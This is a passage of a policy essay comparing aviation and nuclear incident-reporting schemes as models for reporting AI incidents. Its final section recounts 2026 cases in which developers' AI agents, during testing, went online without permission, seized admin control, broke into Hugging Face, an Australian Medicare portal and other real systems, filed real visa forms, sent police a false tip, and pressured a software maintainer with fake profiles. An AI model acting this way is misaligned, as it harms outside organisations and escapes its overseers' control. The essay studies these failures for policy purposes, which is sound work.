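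The associations' fears did not come true. NASA had received a little over 17,000 reports by June 1979, or about 450 a month. Reynard gives a total of more than 297,000 after nineteen years, or roughly 1,450 a month for the period after the change. Air traffic also grew, and nobody knows how many reports the old terms would have attracted, but the narrower waiver was enough to keep reports coming in. Reynard thinks keeping the original waiver would eventually have ended both the waiver and the programme. Reynard also considers use immunity essential, but thinks a reporting system could conceivably start without transactional immunity.

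### Who files now, and by what route

ASRS received 90,100 reports in 2014 and 107,879 in 2019. The total fell to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic reduced air traffic, and recovered to 106,087 by 2023. In its 2026 anniversary account, NASA says ASRS normally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976.

Pilots sent most of the 8,846 reports that arrived in February 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695, and private and other general aviation pilots sent 1,418. Flight attendants sent 1,302, while controllers, mechanics and dispatchers together sent 759, less than 9 per cent. A scheme open to everyone can therefore still receive most of its reports from one profession after fifty years. The figures don't show which group is most candid, because the occupations differ in size and in the protection they receive.

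Most reports now reach NASA through airlines rather than directly from pilots. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a filing based on 2025 intake, estimates up to 126,000 ASRS reports a year, of which airlines forward 107,100, or 85 per cent. Employees fill in a company form under their airline's voluntary programme, and the airline sends selected parts to NASA electronically. The programmes reached pilots in 2002. According to Aero Crew News, they protect employees who make honest mistakes from both discipline at work and action against their licences. Processing all ASRS reports costs NASA about $3 million a year, or around $24 a report.

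The growth in reports has several causes besides trust. Electronic forwarding saves a pilot from reporting the same event twice. Automatic detection also helped, because once computers could spot an aircraft straying from its assigned altitude, its pilot had good reason to file before the FAA called. This fits the earlier model of reporting, since a waiver is worth more to someone who expects to be caught. The FAA warns users of the database that some people file to limit their own culpability, although it considers this less common than it used to be. Even a self-interested report can be useful, because the pilot can explain why the aircraft left its altitude, while the computer records only that it did.

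### Denmark's law of 2001

Denmark's aviation authority had long collected reports from pilots without protecting them from prosecution or keeping their reports from journalists who asked for them. In 1997 the freedom of information law forced the authority to reveal the contents of reports. Airlines complained, and the accident investigators stopped sending the authority extra information. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007).

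Air traffic controllers were hiding events too. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) reports that around 2000 the air traffic control provider, the regulator and professional organisations grew worried that aircraft were passing too close to one another and that fear of punishment was stopping anyone from reporting it. A parliamentary committee asked them to explain the problem, and Parliament voted unanimously for a new law in 2001.

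The law exempts aviation reports from freedom of information requests and makes it an offence to break their confidentiality. A person who reports within 72 hours cannot be prosecuted or disciplined for the event, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The law also makes reporting compulsory, with fines for people who don't report. When a pilot and a controller are both involved, each has to report to be safe, so a controller who has made a mistake has to assume that the pilot is already reporting it. The two organisations in the Epoch AI case similarly each expected the other to publish.

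After two years, Denmark told an international conference that pilots' reports had risen by more than 75 per cent. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) gives a total of 3,617 reports for 2002, about 69 per cent of them on flight operations and 24 per cent on air traffic control. Christensen counted an average of about 3,700 a year up to March 2007, so the increase lasted.

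The Danish authority reasonably credits the new system as a whole, but a host body without enforcement powers could copy only part of it, so it matters which part produced the result.

The legal duty to report is the most obvious alternative explanation to immunity, since Parliament introduced both together. But a duty alone often achieves little. Billings pointed out that Colorado's compulsory scheme for hospitals had produced 17 reports in two years, and argued that all incident reporting is voluntary in practice, because people can always decide that an event falls outside the rules. Danish pilots and controllers were much less able to do that, because the authority gave each profession its own list of events to report, and the other party to an event might well report it.

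Some of the increase also came from the new system's separate category for air traffic reports, many of which described events that the authority had never heard about before. The 75 per cent figure avoids this problem because it compares only pilots' reports, but new forms and publicity may have raised it as well. Attention alone can change the number of reports. After a campaign in late 2002 about aircraft wandering onto runways, recorded cases in Danish private flying rose from 23 that year to 52 the next, then fell to 9 by 2006. The initial rise may simply mean that more people had learned to report them.

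Much of the gain could also have been a recovery from the drop in reporting after confidentiality was broken in 1997. If pilots' reports fell by half after 1997 and stayed at that level until the reform, a 75 per cent rise would have brought them back to only about seven-eighths of the 1996 level. This is a rough estimate, because Denmark does not state which years it used as its baseline.

The fall in reports is better evidence than the rise, because Christensen mentions no change in penalties or legal duties between 1996 and 1998. The public gained access to the reports, and the number submitted fell by half. Designers of AI schemes should probably worry about disclosure at least as much as immunity. NASA can withhold identities under exemptions in the US freedom of information law, but it protects reporters better by returning the strip and destroying the original.

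### Who could play the pilot's part in AI

NASA had no enforcement powers, and its success can look like proof that a host body does not need any. But the FAA stood beside it with the power to ground a pilot, and the waiver was valuable for exactly that reason. Accascina's article prompted a reader, Justin Philip Flores, to raise this point about a proposed industry exchange for AI incident reports. Flores doubted that legislators would offer AI companies immunity, and added that controllers can see an aircraft go astray without anyone's report, whereas the public learns of many AI failures only when the company chooses to tell it. Accascina replied that the exchange would at least provide a common record. (Accascina also wants a public institution in NASA's role.)

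Some of what ASRS does needs no regulator. A host body could hire experts to read reports, phone the people who filed them, remove names, send alerts and thank reporters. It could also issue dated receipts from its first day. The receipts would have no legal force at first. If legislators later created penalties, they could count an early report in the reporter's favour, and engineers could use their receipts to prove when they filed.

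Hospitals have tried to borrow from aviation, with mixed results. The Health Care Blog's *Another Look* (2009) accepts that checklists and simulators served medicine well but calls the "unquestioning embrace" of incident reporting a mistake. Billings had urged caution years before. Medicine already had plenty of reports of mix-ups with certain dangerous drugs, but hospitals had not fixed the problem. Billings thought a reporting system needs wide agreement that people lack information, a respected and independent body to run it, money for experts, and time. AI arguably meets the first condition better than medicine did, at least for what happens inside the laboratories.

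Reporters would be harder to find for AI than for aviation. ASRS reports come from individuals, and a pilot can describe a mistake without revealing the airline's secrets. The pilot also holds a personal licence, which the FAA can threaten to suspend and then leave in place if the pilot reports. Most reports about AI incidents would have to come from companies, which own the logs and the models and have no comparable licence to lose.

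The individuals most like pilots are licensed professionals who use AI at work. In the pharmacy case, the pharmacist who tells the agent to delete the wrong orders has a licence and a professional regulator, which could offer terms like the FAA's without waiting for an AI law. Doctors and lawyers are in a similar position. These professionals would see failures in everyday use, and could explain what they had asked the system to do and why they believed its answer. They would not know if an agent got around its limits during a developer's internal test.

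The engineers and researchers who train the models, run the tests and read the logs could supply the "why" that ASRS was set up to collect, such as the reason somebody left a password where an agent could find it. But they need no licence to do their work, so they have no licence to protect by reporting. An engineer who writes to an outside body risks being fired or sued for breach of confidentiality, and only the employer or a change in the law can remove those risks. The report would also often be about the employer. Hooey stresses that ASRS is not a whistleblowing system, and more than 70 per cent of the reports that Reynard describes contained some human error, usually one that the reporter admitted. A company would see an engineer's report of its own failure as more hostile than that. Removing the company's name may not help much, because only a few companies train such models.

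Outside testers see models before the public does and can compare several developers, but they depend on those developers for access and contracts.

A frontier developer could also follow the airlines' programmes and run its own scheme in which staff report mistakes and near misses without risking discipline. It could agree to send each report automatically to a host body with the names removed. Employees would then have the company's permission to report, a protection that an outside body can't give. Airlines reached this arrangement only after pilots had trusted NASA for a quarter of a century, and a regulator oversaw the airlines throughout. An AI company could refuse to join, or leave if the reports embarrassed it.

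A host body would need someone to vouch for it, whichever workers it asks to report. Before the FAA relaunched its scheme, it went to the pilots' and controllers' associations, whose recommendation gave members reason to believe the FAA's promises. Doctors and pharmacists have similar associations, but most AI engineers do not, so a host body that wanted reports from them would have to earn their trust separately at each laboratory.

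## Getting companies to report: what the nuclear industry did

A host body for AI reports also has to win over the companies that hold most of the evidence. In the 1970s, US electricity companies similarly held the evidence about their own reactors. Their regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), could fine them or close a plant, and they already had to report many kinds of problems to it. Even so, the lesson of a near miss at one plant never reached the operators of another.

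### From Davis-Besse to Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. Cooling water escaped and the pressure in the reactor system fell. But the water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure, and the operators apparently took this to mean that the reactor had enough water. They interfered with the emergency pumps meant to replace the lost water. They were lucky, because the plant was running at only 9 per cent of full power and a second valve stopped the leak after about 20 minutes.

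On 28 March 1979 it happened again at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A light in the control room showed only that the relief valve had been sent a signal to close, so the operators did not realise it was still open. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators were watching the level in the pressurizer and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and the fuel overheated. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), often called the Kemeny Commission, agreed that the event would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. Little radiation escaped, but the commission put the cost at between $1 billion and $2 billion.

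At least three people had seen the danger. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote that the Davis-Besse event could well have damaged the fuel if the reactor had been at full power, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An NRC official pointed out the likely mistake in January 1978. An engineer at another electricity company, the Tennessee Valley Authority, analysed the misleading water level and sent the work to the manufacturer and the NRC. The President's Commission found that nobody passed any of this on to the companies running the plants.

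The commission called the problem a lack of "closure," meaning that people raised and even studied safety issues but did not follow them through or tell those who most needed to know. Even a bulletin might not have been enough. At Three Mile Island, analysts with no nuclear background screened reports from other plants, and those reports could take months to reach the training department. That department held one two-hour class a year on problems at other plants.

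The NRC had plenty of reports but, according to the President's Commission, no systematic way of evaluating them or looking for patterns. The Commission also found that the NRC's analysis of reported incidents concentrated on broken equipment and neglected operators' mistakes. The NRC's predecessor had created an office for this work in 1972 but never fully staffed it, according to an NRC paper. GAO, Congress's auditor, had warned about the gap two months before the accident. Its report, *Opportunities To Improve Nuclear Regulatory Commission Oversight*, describes a safety problem that the NRC discovered at two plants. When NRC staff went back through the reports they already had, they found that the problem had been widespread for some time.

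Mandatory reporting had therefore given the regulator evidence, but no warning had reached the operators. The President's Commission wanted stricter government standards, but it also wanted companies to set and police their own. It recommended that the industry gather and analyse operating experience from every plant and build an international network to share it quickly. It suggested that a body the companies had just created might do this work.

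### What the companies built

That body was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the electricity companies founded in 1979 and still fund. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, includes a long account that INPO wrote about itself. Every organisation licensed to build or run a US commercial reactor has kept up its membership, and INPO now has 22 members. It has a budget of about $110 million and a staff of about 375, many of them on loan from the companies for 18 to 24 months. Chief executives of member companies hold nearly all of its board seats.

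INPO's first system for sharing lessons was the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network. Plants sent INPO accounts of what had gone wrong. INPO's staff screened these along with the reports that plants had to send the NRC, and circulated those that were relevant to other plants.

INPO now sorts its event reports into four levels. Reports at the top two levels contain recommendations that become standards for every member. Those at the third offer further guidance, and members may use the fourth as they see fit. Many of the top reports deal with a trend across several plants. In 2014, for example, INPO responded to a series of significant engineering events with a report on how engineers handle risk. INPO also checks whether members have carried out their corrective actions, a step that was missing before Three Mile Island.

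INPO does most of its checking on site. Teams of INPO staff and experts from other companies visit each plant about every two years, watch crews deal with simulated emergencies and rate the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The plant's chief executive hears the results in person. INPO has also shown the ratings to chief executives at a closed session of their annual conference, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know its rating.

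Companies face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. INPO's members have told it to share its evaluations with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer they own collectively, and the results affect their premiums. A US law, the Price-Anderson Act, also makes reactor owners contribute if the damages from an accident anywhere in the country exceed the responsible company's own cover. Devanney, who writes a blog critical of the NRC, argues that this made plant owners insure one another and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

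INPO promises its members secrecy in return for candour. Members may not pass its reports outside their own organisations or use them to gain an advantage over one another, and they agree to try to keep INPO's documents out of lawsuits. A federal court later let the NRC withhold INPO reports from the public. But if INPO finds something that a company should have reported to the NRC, it tells the company to report it, and undertakes to make sure the NRC finds out if the company does not.

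### Peer pressure at Peach Bottom

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* is the best-known account of how this worked. The title refers to the companies' position after Three Mile Island, when each knew that an accident at another company's plant might end the whole industry. Rees considers INPO a surprising success for self-regulation and attributes it to a sense of community among the companies. But Rees also thinks this community relied on the NRC in the background, because a chief executive who could tolerate other chief executives' disapproval still had to worry about an agency that could close the plant.

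The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a test of both halves of that argument. Zack Pate, then INPO's president, described the history in a confidential letter to the board of Philadelphia Electric, which owned the plant. The company's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

INPO's evaluators found clear signs of decline in December 1984. They returned a year later, sooner than usual, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". He found the managers defensive and wrote again. In April 1986 he went to Philadelphia to complain about an error with the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. Similar errors had happened at other plants, but seven years after Three Mile Island, Philadelphia Electric had still not trained its operators on them.

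The NRC was worried too. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for violations it traced to a pattern of inattention and complacency among the operators, and that autumn its chairman met the chief executive privately. INPO found some improvement in its next evaluation and raised the rating to 4.

On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The NRC learned of this from six General Electric engineers, not from INPO's evaluations or the company. Philadelphia Electric had hired the engineers to make the operators more professional. They told the company's managers what they saw, and when that had no effect, they went to the NRC. The company's investigators later heard allegations that nearly every control room operator had slept or been inattentive at some point in the preceding months. One witness described everyone in the control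 room being asleep at once.

Philadelphia Electric kept blaming the operators and defending head office even while the plant was closed. In August 1987, INPO told a committee of the board that the recovery plan might satisfy the NRC but was unlikely to produce lasting change. The plan did not satisfy the NRC, whose chairman, Lando Zech, rebuked the company's executives in September. A spokesman said it was the strongest tongue-lashing he had heard Zech give (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1987). INPO then put the rating back to 5. The company refused INPO's request to see the evidence from the company's investigation, and agreed only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts.

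In a letter of January 1988, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and said head office was responsible. He also asked the company to show the letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. INPO gave up its usual secrecy to involve those who could cost the company money or keep its reactors closed. Austin resigned within a month, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. An NRC assessment says the company produced a comprehensive plan that April, after "considerable prodding" by the agency and other outside organisations.

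INPO had understood the problem more than two years before the shutdown but could not get the company to fix it. The NRC's fine had not fixed it either, so the case is stronger evidence for the power to close a plant than for the power to fine its owner. INPO did keep the board's attention on the executives, which the NRC might not have done, when the company would have settled for replacing the shift crews. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) set out the NRC staff's plan to act against individual operators on those crews as well.

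### The reports that the law requires

In 1979, while INPO was getting started, the NRC set up an office to analyse operating data. In 1981, as NRC's *Task I.E* records, the two agreed to share what they learned. The NRC then considered making companies take part in the industry's voluntary database of component failures, a choice that an AI regulator may face one day. Instead it let INPO take over the database and had its own staff report to the commissioners twice a year on how well INPO was running it. It also wrote a new rule, published in 1983, that required companies to report significant events. Reporting routine failures stayed voluntary, but the NRC could still decide to make it compulsory.

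Two federal rules govern the mandatory reports. Section 50.72 of the NRC's regulations covers immediate notification. In the version that the NRC adopted in 2000, the deadline depends on the event:

- A plant that declares an emergency must tell the NRC within one hour.
- It has four hours to report events such as an unplanned automatic shutdown of a running reactor.
- It has eight hours for others, including serious damage to one of the main barriers that hold in radiation, or a fault that could have stopped a safety system from doing its job.

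That last category includes many near misses, because it covers any plant condition in which the safety system might have failed, even if the system was never needed.

Section 50.73 requires a written licensee event report, generally within 60 days of discovering the event (30 days until the 2000 revision). The company has to explain what happened and why, including any human error, and assess how serious it was. It must also say what it will do to prevent a repeat and mention earlier events of the same kind at the plant. The two rules overlap heavily, so a single event often leads to a telephone call on the day and a full report two months later.

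Experts at the NRC review the reports for weaknesses in design, operation or equipment, send inspectors where they find one, and alert other plants if the problem may be common. The agency publishes the reports, and its inspectors use them to check other figures. In an inspection procedure, the NRC (2024) instructs them to compare the number of sudden shutdowns in a plant's event reports with the number in its performance statistics.

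| | Reports to the NRC | Reports to INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Why companies send them | Federal law requires it | Members expect it of one another |
| What they cover | Events on a fixed list, including some that harmed nobody | Events, equipment failures and monthly performance data |
| Deadline | 1, 4 or 8 hours for the notification, usually 60 days for the written report | Prompt, by agreement |
| Who can read them | The public, apart from protected details | Members, with some data going to the NRC |
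| If a company ignores the findings | Fines, orders, closure | Pressure on the chief executive and board, then suspension from INPO |

The legal channel is better for counting events, because every plant reports against the same list and outsiders can check the results, while INPO's is better for gathering opinions. After the 1984 visit to Peach Bottom, INPO's evaluators told the company that managers were unwilling to confront poor work, and that people at the plant believed head office would overrule anyone who tried. A list of reportable events would not have produced this observation. It was also too subjective to justify a penalty, and a company would have fought hard to keep it out of a public file.

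Each channel also saves work for the other. The NRC uses operating data that INPO collects, and INPO could screen the NRC's reports from the beginning. A voluntary AI body set up before any mandatory scheme would have no such reports to screen and could not tell which events its members had left out.

### How much credit INPO deserves

US plants have improved a great deal since 1979. INPO reports that the typical plant now runs above 93 per cent of capacity and that workers' collective radiation dose is close to its lowest ever. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because the NRC changed its rules, inspections and training requirements over the same period. Every company also joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, as there were in the chemical industry.

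INPO's secrecy makes its claims difficult to check. It aims to halve the number of "consequential events", its term for the precursors of more serious events, by 2030. One of its executives says in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) that the industry has beaten the annual target every year, while INPO's section of the national report says that the goal "is proving to be challenging". Both statements may be true, but outsiders don't have the figures to check them.

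Some critics thought the arrangement too cosy. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) found that the NRC had yet to verify 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators claimed to have made, and included a warning that the industry could not be trusted to regulate itself. Around that time, safety problems came to light at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, where workers had feared that managers would retaliate if they reported them. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), the NRC imposed a then-record fine of $2.1 million for the safety problems, fined the owner for retaliating against individuals, and ordered it to hire an outside firm to oversee its programme for employees' concerns. INPO has no power to do any of those things, and it too depends on employees speaking up.

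The regulator could be weak as well. In the autumn of 2001, NRC inspectors feared corrosion at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, and prepared an emergency order to close it. Senior officials held off, partly to spare the plant's finances, according to an inspector general's report described in SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. The following February, workers found that leaking fluid had eaten a football-sized hole into the steel of the reactor vessel. In 2003, INPO started a programme of visits to look for this kind of leak.

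### Reporting between countries

The NRC also began collecting reports from abroad. In 1980 the Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the OECD, set up an exchange of incident reports between national regulators. The International Atomic Energy Agency, part of the United Nations system, later joined, and the two agencies now run the scheme together. Participation is voluntary, and the reports circulate among regulators and operators but are not published. By 1984 the NRC was routinely passing foreign reports to INPO.

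The next change followed the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until monitors at a Swedish plant had picked up the fallout two days later. That September, countries adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which obliges a government to warn others at once if an accident releases radiation that may cross a border and endanger people there. The convention sets no penalty for silence, but a government that hides a large release can expect its neighbours to detect the radiation. Most AI incidents would be harder for outsiders to detect.

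Operators responded separately by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989 to do internationally what INPO did in the United States. INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre, one of four worldwide, where it collects event reports from its region and passes on those from elsewhere. Politics sometimes limits this sharing. INPO says that US export controls have reduced what it can share, and according to Gallier's interview, several companies moved from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre because of Russia's war in Ukraine. An exchange of AI incident reports between American and Chinese developers would face similar problems, probably sooner.

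### Would it work for frontier developers?

INPO had four advantages: a small number of companies, a shared fate, products that did not compete, and a strong regulator. Frontier AI developers are also few, but the group is less stable. Nobody can start up a commercial reactor in the United States without a licence, so INPO can always find out who ought to be a member. But a new AI developer can train a model without applying to anyone. INPO now has a mild version of this problem. Place, the executive in Gallier's interview, says INPO has had little communication with some designers of new reactors, many of whom are working on very small ones.

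Frontier AI developers' interests are only partly aligned. As with chemical companies, one company's accident can hurt them all. But reactor owners also had a common insurer and were required by law to share the cost of an accident, and AI developers have no comparable arrangement. In 1979 most electricity customers could not change supplier, so no company expected to gain business from Three Mile Island. An AI company's customers can switch to a rival the same day, so the rival may well expect to gain sales from a competitor's accident.

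The biggest difference between nuclear operators and AI developers is competition. Electricity is the same whoever generates it, and in 1979 most American power companies sold it in their own territories, so a company lost nothing by telling another how its pump had failed. Frontier AI developers compete on the systems that fail, and a full account of an incident might reveal how a company trains a model or what an unreleased one can do. The designers of new reactors are a closer comparison than the companies that run the old ones, because they have investors and designs to protect. INPO is having to negotiate non-disclosure agreements with some of them before it can talk to them. An AI developer could still explain how an agent got hold of a password without revealing how it trained the agent, but its lawyers would want to read every report first, which would make the reports slower and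 blander.

Some laws now require frontier developers to report serious incidents, but no American agency keeps inspectors at AI laboratories as the NRC does at nuclear plants. At Peach Bottom, contractors could take their account to the NRC, the NRC's shutdown order made the board listen, and INPO could threaten to show the agency its findings. An industry-run body for AI would have no comparable regulator to support it.

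Several of INPO's methods would also work for AI. A host body could borrow engineers from developers to screen reports, grade its warnings so that companies know which to act on first, and later ask each company what it did about them. Insurers could require developers to take part without a new law. Ratings would be harder to adopt because they depend on visits, which developers can refuse.

Developers that already take safety seriously would probably cooperate with such a body, but a developer that behaved like Philadelphia Electric could ignore it. Philadelphia Electric held out against both INPO and the NRC for more than three years.

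## What AI companies disclosed in 2026, and how late

In 2026, several of frontier developers' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems or acted on live websites without permission. The developers had no equivalent of the NRC to answer to. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly required companies to report such events, and that none of the events had clearly met the definitions in state laws. The disclosures from that year therefore give some idea of what companies report when little compels them to.

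All the cases in the table happened during training or testing. "By" marks the latest date on which a step can have happened.

| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Publication | Who told the public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July (the break-in), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australian government |
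| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | By late July | By 18 September | 18 September | *Wall Street Journal* |
| Anthropic's Claude enters four outside systems | One in January, three by July | Three by 30 July, one in August | By 9 September | 30 July (three), 9 September (one) | Anthropic |
| Claude files US visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | By 9 October | By 9 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
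| Claude sends Philadelphia police a false tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic and the police |
| Agents target outsiders in a UK government test | July | By 4 August | Unclear | 4 August | UK AI Security Institute |

### The warnings before Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether the intruder had reached any of its data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools detected suspicious activity inside its research network. OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords among files that the company's AI agents had collected, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the break-in. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*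 that this is how OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

Two days from alert to announcement is quick, but OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. The company's technical report, which OpenAI published on 26 August, gives the dates:

- On about 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another in a shared software store and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.
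- On 27 June, a security alarm went off. Responders traced it to a test of the agents' hacking ability, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the software store had crashed, responders found that agents had gained an administrator's control over it. They took it offline and tightened the rules, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

Four days later, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and says that the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood how significant the messages between agents were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed the signs and failed to act on them.

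The engineers who understood the Davis-Besse valve problem before Three Mile Island also could not get the warning to the people who needed it. In OpenAI's case everyone worked for the same company, which makes the failure harder to excuse. Even with a perfect form and a generous safe harbour, an outside host body would have received no report in May or June unless somebody at OpenAI had recognised the events as worth reporting.

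### An email to a public inbox

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

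OpenAI found the Medicare portal breach by searching billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face incident, and had recorded it internally by 12 August. It did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency read the email for almost 36 hours. Agency staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email arrived. The government then made the breach public, as *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported on 24 September.

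Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) reports that the models had reached four agencies in June. Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI also admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation. On 6 October, its chief strategy officer appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded that it had mishandled the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

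OpenAI had a good reason not to publish straight away, since announcing an unrepaired flaw invites other people to use it. That reason did not justify keeping the flaw from the agency that could repair it, which OpenAI did for at least 29 days. Part of the last two weeks of the delay suited the Australian government. The tabled messages show its staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to do so.

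### One supplier's mistake at four developers

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all used an outside firm, Irregular, for some of their security testing. Irregular's tests had models try to break into the systems of imaginary companies, in an environment that should have been sealed off from the internet. A misconfiguration left it connected, and models from all four developers got into real systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told the developers in late July.

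On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had entered the systems of three organisations (PBS, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Google said nothing publicly about its own three cases until the *Wall Street Journal* approached it, and confirmed them on 18 September. Sabin (2026) adds in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had contacted the affected companies.

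Google said it did not consider the episode misalignment, meaning a model pursuing something other than what its developers intended. The fictional company in the test had the same name as a real one. Gemini mistook real systems for part of the test and, according to Google, stopped each time it realised the mistake. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which summarises the press coverage, quotes a Google executive as saying the model had "acted appropriately". That may be a fair judgement of the model, but it is a poor reason for silence, because the fault was in a testing arrangement that other developers also relied on.

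The separate announcements also misled people by obscuring how much of what happened involved one supplier, Irregular. Constantin observes that for months the press had described a string of breakouts by different models at different companies, which made the incidents seem to be about what models can now do. A host body that received four reports naming Irregular could have made the connection in a day or two and told the firm's other customers.

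Anthropic's prompt announcement turned out to be incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did, but overlooked a set in which the models also had internet access. Its staff found that set in August while gathering records that METR, an outside research group that tests AI models, had asked to see. The set contained a fourth incident, which dated from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Automatic filters picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and this turned up no further cases as serious.

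### Real forms and a government test

On 9 October Anthropic published a third batch of cases. In one, which Hoefer uses as an example of a control incident, Claude had sent the US State Department 20 incomplete visa applications instead of filling in a practice form. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and 19 to August. None had gone any further when Anthropic discovered them. The gap suggests that nobody noticed the May application, or that whoever noticed it did not fix the test.

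On 18 July, while practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police site, saying that it might have information. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police then found the tip in their records, labelled as spam and never passed to a detective.

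In the UK case, unlike the others, a government body ran the test. The AI Security Institute was examining Anthropic's Mythos 5 when agents using the model targeted real people and organisations. A congressional letter from the Office of Rep. Casar describes the most serious behaviour: an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person who oversaw it. The institute published its own account on 4 August, within five weeks of the event and sooner than most of the companies published theirs, even though the incident embarrassed it as well as Anthropic.

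### Slow to notice, slow to tell

For five cases, the dates are enough to divide the delay roughly into parts. Where a source gives only a month or a phrase such as "late July", the table shows a range or a limit.

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Detection to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 6–8 days | 1 day | 2 days |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | At least 43 days |
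| False police tip | 9–11 weeks | 1–2 weeks | 1–3 weeks |
| Claude's January case | 6–8 months | Up to 39 days | 9–39 days |
| Gemini | Up to 13 weeks | Up to 8 weeks | At least 7 weeks |

In the Hugging Face, Philadelphia and January cases, the companies took longer to notice the event than to announce it once they had. The same may be true of the Medicare and Gemini cases, but there the companies also waited six or seven weeks after detection to disclose what had happened. The Hugging Face figures date detection to the alert of 19 July. Counting instead from 26 May, when the internal team first saw agents getting onto the internet, OpenAI took 56 days to tell the public that it had lost control of some of its agents.

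Hoefer treats the delay in detecting an incident as separate from the delay in disclosing it, and the two call for different remedies. Critics tend to combine them. Authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the false tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), but Anthropic did not know about the tip for most of that time. A rule requiring companies to report promptly after discovery would have shortened the wait in Australia but done almost nothing in Philadelphia, where Anthropic needed a faster way to spot a stray form among its transcripts.

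Slow detection doesn't excuse late disclosure, though, because how soon a company finds an incident depends on how hard it looks. OpenAI and Anthropic had the records all along, but they looked hardest after July. OpenAI found the Medicare case when it searched its old runs after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's largest search followed the discovery of its January case.

### Who told the public first

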